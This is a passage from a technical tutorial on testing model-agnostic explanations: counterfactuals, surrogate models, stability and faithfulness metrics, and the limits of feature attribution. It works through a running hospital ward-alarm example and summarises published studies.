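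The same network scored all the students in this example, but the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that when a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, this is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE for this. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k together and minimises

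(1/k) Σ yloss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K), with K_ij = 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

The yloss term penalises a counterfactual that misses the desired output y or only just reaches it. The determinant det(K) measures diversity. It is zero if two counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) mentions the average distance between pairs as another way to measure diversity.

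For yes/no inputs, dist is the share of inputs that differ. The counterfactuals "normal lactate" and "no X-ray" differ from each other in two of three inputs, so their diversity is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. But with λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 1 and the score treated as a probability, the best pair for the ward-alarm patient is "normal lactate" and "no X-ray and normal breathing". The change in breathing makes the pair more diverse and moves the score further below the threshold, but it isn't needed to silence the alarm. An analyst should therefore undo each change in turn and query the model again. Restoring fast breathing gives a score of 0.40, so removing the X-ray is enough.

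Counterfactuals can be close to the original case and diverse but still be implausible (unlike cases that occur) or infeasible (impossible for someone to bring about). Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advising someone to get a higher degree and become younger. In a test on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues kept each input within the range found in the training data, which excludes impossible values but not impossible combinations of values. DiCE lets the user set limits or choose which inputs may change. Mothilal and colleagues also propose filtering out counterfactuals that violate known causal relations.

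Such filters improve advice but can hide a fault from a safety engineer. On the ward where L always equals P, a plausibility filter would reject changing either one alone and return a patient with both normal lactate and no X-ray. This patient scores 0.20, but nobody could tell which change stopped the alarm. The engineer should search without the filter, then judge whether the invented patient could occur in real use.

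Asking for several counterfactuals is of limited help because a case may have very many. If changing any two of 20 yes/no inputs flips a model's output, one case has 190 equally near counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues note that anchors aren't always unique either, and prove that both anchors and counterfactuals can be uninformative when the model is complex (see the section on what a correct explanation can show). An analyst who suspects a particular input should hold all the others fixed and allow only that one to change.

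Counterfactuals are well suited to near-miss analysis, in which an investigator asks how a case that went wrong differed from one that would have gone right. For the missed patient, a tool that looks for the fewest changes will identify the missing X-ray, because no other single change triggers the alarm.

### A readable copy of the whole model

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on many records and trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a list of rules, to predict the black box's outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that the analyst must judge the surrogate's accuracy against the black box as well as the original data. In engineering, "surrogate" usually means a fast emulator of a computationally demanding simulation, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues,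 2026). Such an emulator may itself be a black box.

Analysts usually judge a copy by how well it agrees with the model, which is called fidelity. For yes/no outputs, fidelity is the share of cases in which the copy and the model give the same answer, and for scores it is often R-squared. Analysts should compute it on records not used to train the copy.

A decision tree reproduces the ward alarm exactly by testing whether lactate is high and, if so, whether there is a portable X-ray. With 50/50 inputs, the same tree predicts the score with an R-squared of 0.96, missing only the effect of breathing. Agreement needs to be compared with a baseline, however, because a copy that never sounds the alarm would agree with the model for 75% of these patients, as would a tree that splits only on lactate.

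A larger copy usually matches the model more closely but is harder to read. *LIMEtree* (2020) proves that a tree with one leaf for each combination of yes/no inputs can match a model perfectly, and describes this as extreme overfitting. Such a tree would need at most eight leaves for the ward-alarm model, but could need more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured this trade-off on 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, wrote formulas to imitate the models, using only queries to them. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and reached a mean R-squared of 0.976. An analyst's formula with 42 terms, still too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, reached 0.959.

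A small tree can copy a black box more closely if the inputs used to query the black box are chosen well. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used active sampling, generating new inputs for the black box to label while the tree grows. Its trees matched the black box's predictions more often than ordinary decision trees of the same size did.

### High agreement can hide a dangerous error

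In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), decision trees agreed with neural networks in 89% of cases on average, and the paper describes such a tree as a trustworthy explanation in most cases. For safety, it matters most which cases make up the other 11%, where the tree and the network disagree.

A simple copy can be misleading even when it agrees with the model in 99% of cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and its staff take a portable X-ray of almost everyone with high lactate. An analyst imitates the ward alarm with a single rule, "sound the alarm if lactate is high".

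| Patients | Number | Model's alarms | Copy's alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| High lactate, portable X-ray | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 100% |
| High lactate, no portable X-ray | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 99% |

All the errors occur among the 1% of patients for whom the alarm matters most. The copy raises the alarm for them and the real model does not, so a regulator who reviewed only the copy would conclude that the model responds to high lactate and does not use staff concern.

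*DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall agreement may be an inadequate measure when the data are imbalanced or some errors cost more than others. Measuring agreement separately for alarms and non-alarms, a common remedy for imbalance, doesn't help here because the copy matches all of the model's 1,900 alarms and 98.8% of its 8,100 non-alarms. The analyst can find the fault only by measuring agreement separately for patients with high lactate and no X-ray, and has to think of that group in advance.

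Real surrogates also match the original model better for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used small decision trees and sums of curves, one curve for each input, to imitate logistic regressions and neural networks. On law-school data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was up to 13.5 percentage points below the average.

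On intensive-care data, the size of the gap between the sexes depended on the measure. When a tree imitated a logistic regression, agreement for the worse-served sex was only 0.6 points below the average. But the area under the curve, which here measures how well the tree's scores separate the patients the model flags from the rest, differed by 8.1 points between men and women. Balagopalan and colleagues tried training the trees on equal numbers from each group, but this didn't reliably close the gaps.

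A copy can miss a severe fault in a model with little effect on the average difference between the two. In one of the stroke models, Liu and Yang planted an error that reversed the effect of unconsciousness. The error changed the prediction for only 1% of patients, but by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. If a copy missed this error but was otherwise unchanged, its average difference from the model would increase by only about 0.04. For models of this type, the language model's formulas already differed from the original by 0.14 on average.

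The language model found the planted error in all three runs, but reported it in a separate list of problems that Liu and Yang had asked for. Those lists also need checking, since 60% of the problems that a program could check, across all the models, failed a preset test, mostly because the effects were real but small.

A global surrogate is therefore useful for an overall review, where it helps a regulator see which inputs dominate and where to look next. For any case that matters, the reviewer should query the model itself. A random test set of 1,000 patients from the hospital above would contain only about ten with high lactate and no X-ray. The analyst can create more by setting P to 0 in every record with high lactate, and then compare the model's output with the copy's.

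## Testing whether an explanation is stable and faithful

An analyst can check a surrogate tree by counting how often its predictions match the model's. A heatmap or a list of Shapley values makes no predictions, so it needs other tests, which cover stability and faithfulness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or slightly alters the case. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model does. Both differ from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks.

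A model's accuracy cannot replace these tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) benchmarked LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and found that the explanations did not always correlate with the models' predictive performance.

A sensible order runs from the cheapest test to the most demanding:

1. Rerun the method with new random seeds.
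2. Alter the case slightly and explain it again.
3. Measure how well the attributions predict the model's outputs near the case.
4. Delete and insert features in the order of their importance.
5. Randomise the model and check that the explanation changes.
6. Run the method on a model with a planted fault.

The first four tests need only queries. Researchers designed the last two for models they could train themselves, but a customer with query access can run simple versions of both.

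### Rerunning the method

The usual measure of agreement between two runs is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over all pairs of runs to measure LIME's consistency. Five runs are a reasonable start. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its own stability score for LIME, SHAP and DiCE depended little on the number of runs, apart from a mild distortion on one dataset with only five.

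Rank correlation can hide the changes that matter most. If two runs order the ward-alarm inputs as L, P, B and L, B, P, the correlation is 0.5, but the same swap of second and third place in a list of 20 features gives 0.998. People who read only the top of the list need a measure that focuses on it. One option is the Jaccard index, the overlap score that Chugh and colleagues used to compare LIME with its successors. Another is rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives the most weight to the first places.

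*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that confidently rejected a loan applicant. In one SHAP run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The runs used different random samples of 100 background records, a common sample size in SHAP's own tutorials. Across several datasets and models, the distance between two sets of SHAP values could be small even when the top feature had changed.

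Hwang and colleagues judged how much variation is too much by comparing it with the variation among random shuffles of a shared ranking. They also changed one seed at a time to separate the effect of retraining the model from the effect of rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did on smaller datasets, and less on larger ones. An analyst who retrains a model and sees a new explanation should therefore first check how much the explanation changes when SHAP is rerun on the old model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls this variation between seeds a noise floor, and a difference smaller than the noise floor is no evidence that anything has changed.

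If the top features change from run to run, the explanation is unstable. Using more samples or more background records may fix this. If it doesn't, the analyst should report the features as tied. Repeatable results can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background by a few cluster centres made SHAP more repeatable, but the values could then differ sharply from those computed with the full training data.

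### Altering the case slightly

The local Lipschitz estimate measures how fast an explanation changes as the case changes:

Lip(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here a(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. The analyst makes many small changes to x, explains each altered case and keeps the largest ratio.

LIME does very badly on this test because of its ranges. In the earlier example, the score rises steadily with breathing rate, but a patient just below the top quarter gets a coefficient of 0.17 and a patient just above it gets 0.50. For patients at 0.74 and 0.76 on the rescaled breathing rate, the ratio is 0.33/0.02, or about 17. This ratio grows without limit as the two patients approach the boundary. Occlusion with 0 as the stand-in gives the same two patients values of 0.74 and 0.76, so its ratio is 1.

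However, a large ratio does not always mean that an explanation is faulty. Against an all-zero background, the ward-alarm patient with L = B = P = 1 has Shapley values of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. If lactate becomes normal, they change to 0, 0.10 and 0, which gives a ratio of 0.45. Both explanations are correct, because the X-ray stops mattering when lactate is normal. A program that printed the same chart for every patient would get the best possible ratio, 0.

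*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a related objection, that such tests assume the model treats numerically or visually close inputs as similar. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output instead of the change in the input, which allows an explanation to change a lot when the prediction does. If the explanation changes a lot while the output hardly changes, the explanation method is the first thing to suspect, and a few occlusion queries on both inputs can help confirm that it is at fault.

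### Measuring local fit

LIME's R-squared measures local fit, but it can miss changes in the explanation. In an experiment with a random forest, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that the R-squared stayed essentially constant while LIME's coefficients changed. Shapley values have no comparable check, since they add up to the right total by construction.

Infidelity works for any list of attributions. Yeh and colleagues introduced it, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

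INFD = E[(Σ a_j I_j − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

where I is a random perturbation. The sum is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the square bracket holds the drop that occurs. Lower is better. When the perturbation sets some of the ward-alarm patient's inputs to 0, I_j is 1 for those inputs and 0 for the others.

| Attributions | L | B | P | Infidelity, one input changed | Infidelity, any set changed |
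|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Shapley, all-zero background | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.02 |
| Shapley, background with portable X-ray only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.04 |

The fifth column averages over the three single changes, and the last over all eight sets of inputs, including the empty one. Occlusion does best in the fifth column and the all-zero Shapley values do best in the last, so the result depends on which perturbations are chosen. In the last column, occlusion ties with an explanation that hides the X-ray completely. Occlusion makes its errors when L and P change together, because it counts their joint effect twice. The explanation that hides the X-ray makes equally large errors when P changes and L does not, which are the cases a safety engineer cares about.

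Taking the square root makes the result easier to judge. An infidelity of 0.04 means a typical error of 0.20 in the predicted drop, which is large for an alarm with a threshold of 0.5.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test the ranking of the features rather than their values. Deletion starts from the full case and replaces the features one at a time, beginning with the most important. The output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good. For d features, both areas are

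area = (1/d) Σ ½ [f(x_{k−1}) + f(x_k)], summed over k = 1 to d

where x_k is the case after k steps. The table gives the results for the ward-alarm patient with L = B = P = 1 when zeros replace the inputs.

| | Order L, P, B | Order L, B, P |
|---|---|---|
| Scores during deletion | 0.80, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.25 |
| Scores during insertion | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 |
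| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.483 | 0.383 |

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values computed against an all-zero background all rank the features in the order L, P, B. Of the six possible orders, this one has the best insertion area, but L, B, P has the best deletion area. A team that chose explanations by deletion area alone would therefore prefer L, B, P, which ranks the spurious feature, P, last.

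The interaction term 0.40LP causes the contradiction. Deletion removes L first, which reduces the term to zero. Removing P then changes nothing, while removing B still lowers the score by 0.10. Insertion restores L first, so restoring P next adds the full 0.40.

Two measures for explanations that only name a set of features can disagree about which explanation is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the named features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other features, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 for L and P and 0.70 for L and B, so it favours L and B, which leaves out the X-ray (P). Sufficiency is 0.10 for L and P and 0.40 for L and B, so it favours the explanation that includes the X-ray.

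Agreement between deletion and insertion wouldn't show that a ranking is faithful either. Suppose the replacement values come from a patient with a portable X-ray and no other abnormality. The deletion areas stay the same, but the insertion areas become 0.617 for L, P, B and 0.65 for L, B, P. Both tests now favor the ranking that puts the X-ray last. SHAP also gives P zero when it uses the same patient as its background, so the tests wouldn't reveal that SHAP had missed the effect of P.

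Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that this kind of favouritism is general. They prove that for a linear model, RISE, occlusion and two gradient methods (integrated gradients and gradient times input) get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros. If the test adds random noise instead, plain gradients (also called saliency) and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score best. This is because setting a pixel to zero changes a linear model's output by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise, so the pixel's own value matters only when it is set to zero.

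Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the choice of replacement values. The insertion ranking was much steadier across 11 choices, but for a bad reason. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution. The method that gets the classifier away from these off-distribution images fastest therefore scores best. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images that were not off-distribution.

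None of the replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic, and generative infilling didn't solve the problem. Their own replacement does better, but creating it requires access to the network's internal layers. One of their checks, however, needs only a single query, in which the analyst submits an input made entirely of replacement values. Such an input shouldn't favor any class, but for most of the replacements they checked, the classifier still predicted one with confidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also reports that black images with no content can produce high confidence.

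The names of the measures can also be misleading. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compute their deletion area from the model's uncertainty, not from its score. Removing L takes the ward-alarm score from 0.80 to 0.20. If that score is a probability, the model is now exactly as certain of the opposite answer, so the uncertainty curve doesn't change even though the alarm has stopped. A report should state which output the area is computed from, the replacement values, and the number of features changed at each step.

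Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, avoids unfamiliar inputs in another way. The analyst removes the highest-ranked features from all the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, this counts against the ranking. But the new model may use a substitute for a removed feature. On the ward where L always equals P, removing P does not reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied on it heavily. ROAR therefore measures which information the task requires rather than which information the existing model uses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) also points out that people often explain models they cannot retrain.

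### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. To test this, as Picard and colleagues describe it, researchers originally randomised a network's weights progressively, or trained a network on random labels so that it could learn nothing about the classes. An explanation method fails the test if its heatmap still looks the same. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), such tests showed that some techniques respond to the structure of the image rather than to what the model has learned.

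Those results concern gradient and other white-box methods. A perturbation method uses only the model's outputs, so it is less likely to fail in this way, but its settings and software can still create patterns. Someone with query access can test for this by replacing the model with a short program that returns the same score for every input. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP should then give zero for every feature. RISE should give a flat map, because each region's value is the constant score. If the map brightens towards the centre or follows the edges of the superpixels, the masks or the segmentation produced the pattern.

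This test catches only gross faults. SHAP with the portable-X-ray background would pass because it gives zeros for the constant program, but it would still hide P in the real model.

### Planting a fault

The last test requires a model with a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to new images and measured how often the network switched its prediction to that class. A network counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

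The study tested four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. It compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When a faulty network was shown a tagged image, the ideal heatmap would highlight only the tag. On hand X-rays, similarity to this ideal was between 0.65 and 0.81, so the methods could confirm a visible signal that the tester already suspected. All four performed poorly on the blurred background.

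The false alarms are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues also showed tagged images to the normal networks, which ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the similarity of their heatmaps to an ideal one highlighting only the tag was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty networks. For plain gradients, similarity was higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on such a heatmap is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

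To imitate a tester who doesn't know about the tag, they explained predictions only for images without it. They compared the heatmaps from the faulty and normal networks, reasoning that similar heatmaps would give a tester no cause for concern. Guided backpropagation gave similarities of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods gave 0.32 to 0.42, so their heatmaps differed between the networks. But a tester with only one network has no second set of heatmaps to compare, and the heatmaps don't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture.

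Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend such models for deployment. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanations tested. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV is a model-specific method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names.

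These experiments used only images and did not include LIME or SHAP. Their results are still consistent with how LIME has performed. It revealed the visible snow behind the wolves, but it cannot isolate an effect spread over a whole image, such as sepia. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the tester doesn't know the signal, and is more optimistic, concluding that some explanations may be effective.

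A customer who can only query a model can still plant a fault by wrapping the model in a small program. The program passes each record to the vendor's model and changes the score when a chosen condition holds, for example adding 0.30 when the patient arrived at night and is breathing fast. The customer then runs the explanation method on the program's output, with the same background data, number of samples and other settings as in real use.

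A colleague should choose the condition, keep it secret, and also supply some unaltered programs to check for false alarms. The test cases should not all be daytime patients, because changing a single input or computing Shapley values against an all-zero baseline would reveal nothing about this fault in those patients. Passing the test shows only that the procedure can find faults of similar kind and size.

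The ward-alarm model can serve as such a test, with its reliance on staff concern as the planted fault. If a hospital applied SHAP to this model using a background of patients who all had portable X-rays, the hospital would discover the problem with that background before trusting the explanations of a real model.

### When explanation methods disagree

Many analysts apply several methods to the same prediction and look for agreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues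 turned these habits into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's measure for a set of features that the user selects.
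- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

For the ward-alarm patient, the two sets of Shapley values in the infidelity table have a feature agreement of 0.5 for the top two features, a rank correlation of 0.5 and a pairwise rank agreement of 0.67. Occlusion and the all-zero Shapley values score 1 on all six measures, although occlusion gives P 0.40 and the Shapley values give it 0.20. Only occlusion shows the important fact that the alarm would not have sounded without the X-ray, so perfect agreement in rank and sign does not mean that two explanations are equally informative.

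Krishna and colleagues then compared two model-agnostic methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, with four gradient methods. They tested them on records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each (COMPAS), 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each (German Credit), 127,600 sentences from news articles and a large collection of photographs. On a neural network for the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave feature rankings that were negatively correlated for several people. Random sampling cannot explain much of this disagreement, because they calculated Kernel SHAP's values from all 128 sets of features and increased the number of LIME's samples until its results settled.

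The methods disagreed more on text, where they rarely put the same word in the same position among the top 11. On photographs, the two model-agnostic methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same superpixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Methods can agree more easily on the ranking of a few large regions than on the ranking of thousands of pixels, so these figures don't show that model-agnostic methods are more faithful.

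In a second study, 25 participants from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. When they saw disagreement and Kernel SHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is particularly risky in safety work, because people tend to pick the explanation that makes the model look sensible.

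Fourteen participants reported meeting such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had a personal rule of thumb for choosing a method, five had no way to decide and two used a measure such as fidelity. None of these approaches explains why the methods disagree. The methods often measure different things, as the earlier calculations for the ward-alarm patient show, in which case both explanations can be correct.

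Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead, training neural networks to be accurate and also to give similar explanations under plain gradients and integrated gradients. On Californian housing data, pairwise agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the training had not targeted, rose from 56% to 79%. The training reduced accuracy somewhat, by less than two percentage points on another dataset.

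They suspect that the training pushes the network towards a linear model, for which many methods give similar answers. They also say that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. Consensus doesn't make a model safe either. In the ward where L always equals P, a developer could train a nearly linear model that relies entirely on P, and occlusion, LIME and marginal Shapley values would all agree about it.

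### When the tests disagree

Software libraries make it easy to run many tests at once. Quantus collects measures of faithfulness, robustness and other properties, and OpenXAI provides a benchmark with its own measures. Two of OpenXAI's measures are the prediction gap on important features, which should be large after perturbing the top features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features, which should be small after perturbing the rest. If the perturbation sets inputs to 0, the explanation that names L and B for the ward-alarm patient scores better on the first measure (0.70 against 0.60), while the one that names L and P scores better on the second (0.10 against 0.40).

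Such conflicts also appear in real evaluations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another. Some measures also depended strongly on settings that their developers had not documented.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar trade-off among eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in missing features. They tested these on tables of financial, medical and census data, so the result directly concerns model-agnostic explanations. No version was best on every measure. Versions that concentrated the SHAP values on a few features scored better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes in the input, while the less sensitive versions scored better on deletion. The measures also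 poorly predicted how clear fraud analysts found the explanations.

Comparing explanations with expert opinion doesn't resolve the conflict. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* cites work on medical images in which the best method highlighted the diagnostically relevant regions with 41% accuracy. That figure depends on the quality of both the method and the model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker on the image, a faithful heatmap will highlight the marker and will poorly match the regions a radiologist outlined.

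Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure of faithfulness can be correct, because an explanation can mean different things. A list of important features may mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can produce opposite rankings, and recommend choosing a measure based on how people will use the explanation.

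They illustrate this with a bank that must give a rejected applicant two reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so the notice names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either one on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

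### Results that rule an explanation out

A test can rule out an explanation when it checks a definite claim and its result doesn't depend on how other methods perform. The simplest such test takes one query. Suppose someone presents P's Shapley value of zero as proof that the alarm doesn't depend on the X-ray. The analyst sets P to 0 and gets a score of 0.40, which refutes the claim. The Shapley value is still correct for its own background, but it can't be used to show that the alarm ignores the X-ray.

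*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns this idea into routine checks. One counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Another compares several models of about equal accuracy. If their explanations rank different features first, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature. On the ward where L always equals P, marginal Shapley values rank P first for the model 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.40P and L first for 0.10 + 0.60L + 0.10B. Changing P moves the first model's prediction by 0.40 and the second's by 0, while changing L moves them by 0.20 and 0.60, so the explanations pass. An interaction can make a correct explanation fail such a check, so a single failure is a reason to run more queries before rejecting the method.

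Three other results should stop an analyst from using an explanation procedure as it stands. If the top features change between runs, the list cannot support a claim about which feature ranks first. If the explanation stays the same when a program that always gives the same output replaces the model, it does not describe the model. If the procedure misses a planted fault of the kind that matters, its failure to find that fault in the real model is no evidence that the fault is absent. If it also reports the fault in unaltered models, reporting it in the real model is no evidence that the fault is present.

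Deletion and insertion areas, infidelity, the Lipschitz estimate and R-squared usually only rank methods and have no natural pass mark. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most measures give only a rough indication of how a method performs relative to others, because the true attributions are unknown. To address this, it provides a set of unit tests for attribution methods. A developer can still set a limit in advance for a particular use, such as a maximum error of 0.05 in the predicted score when staff concern is absent, and then check it directly on patients with high lactate and no X-ray.

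## What can and cannot be inferred from a correctly computed explanation

An explanation can be free of error and still leave open what the model would do if an input changed. Compare the ward-alarm model with an additive alarm model, in which each input has its own fixed effect:

f = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.10B + 0.20P

Both models give the patient with L = B = P = 1 a score of 0.80. Against an all-zero background, the Shapley values are also the same for both: 0.40 for L, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for P. But without the portable X-ray (P = 0), the ward-alarm score falls to 0.40 and the alarm stops, while the additive score falls to 0.60 and the alarm still sounds. Nobody can tell from the original score and Shapley values alone which model produced them, but one query with P set to 0 is enough to find out.

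### What attributions reveal about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness (also called efficiency), which means that the attributions add up to the full difference from the background score. The second is linearity, which the paper defines for models that add up a separate function of each input. Each input's attribution must equal the one its function would receive alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME lacks completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

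Suppose a model has one input, x, with a background value of 0, and the case being explained has x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at x = 1 minus the score at x = 0, so the attribution doesn't depend on how the score behaves between or just beyond those values.

| Score as a function of x | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Score at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
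| 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 2 − 2x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The top three functions have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the score in one, lowers it in another and has no effect in the third. In the bottom row, the attribution is zero although the score is falling steeply. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the input would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the score is independent of the input.

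Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model near the case, such as "raising x raises the score" and "raising x lowers the score", and chooses between them after seeing the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis "raises" when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "lowers" is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem states that

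specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "raises" gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The two add up to 1 in both cases, and no way of reading the attributions can achieve a higher sum.

The proof assumes that the input can vary around the case and that some of the background lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow any given pattern near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, whatever a model does near the case, someone can construct the part of the function near the background so that the attribution takes any chosen value. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for inputs with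 more than a few distinct values. The theorem doesn't formally cover yes/no inputs, although the two alarm models show a similar ambiguity.

These failures don't require a specially constructed model. For the function ax² − x at x = 1, with a background divided equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for functions of this kind between a quarter and a half.

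Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of such an inference. In a 2021 analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows that the values alone are not enough to support this conclusion.

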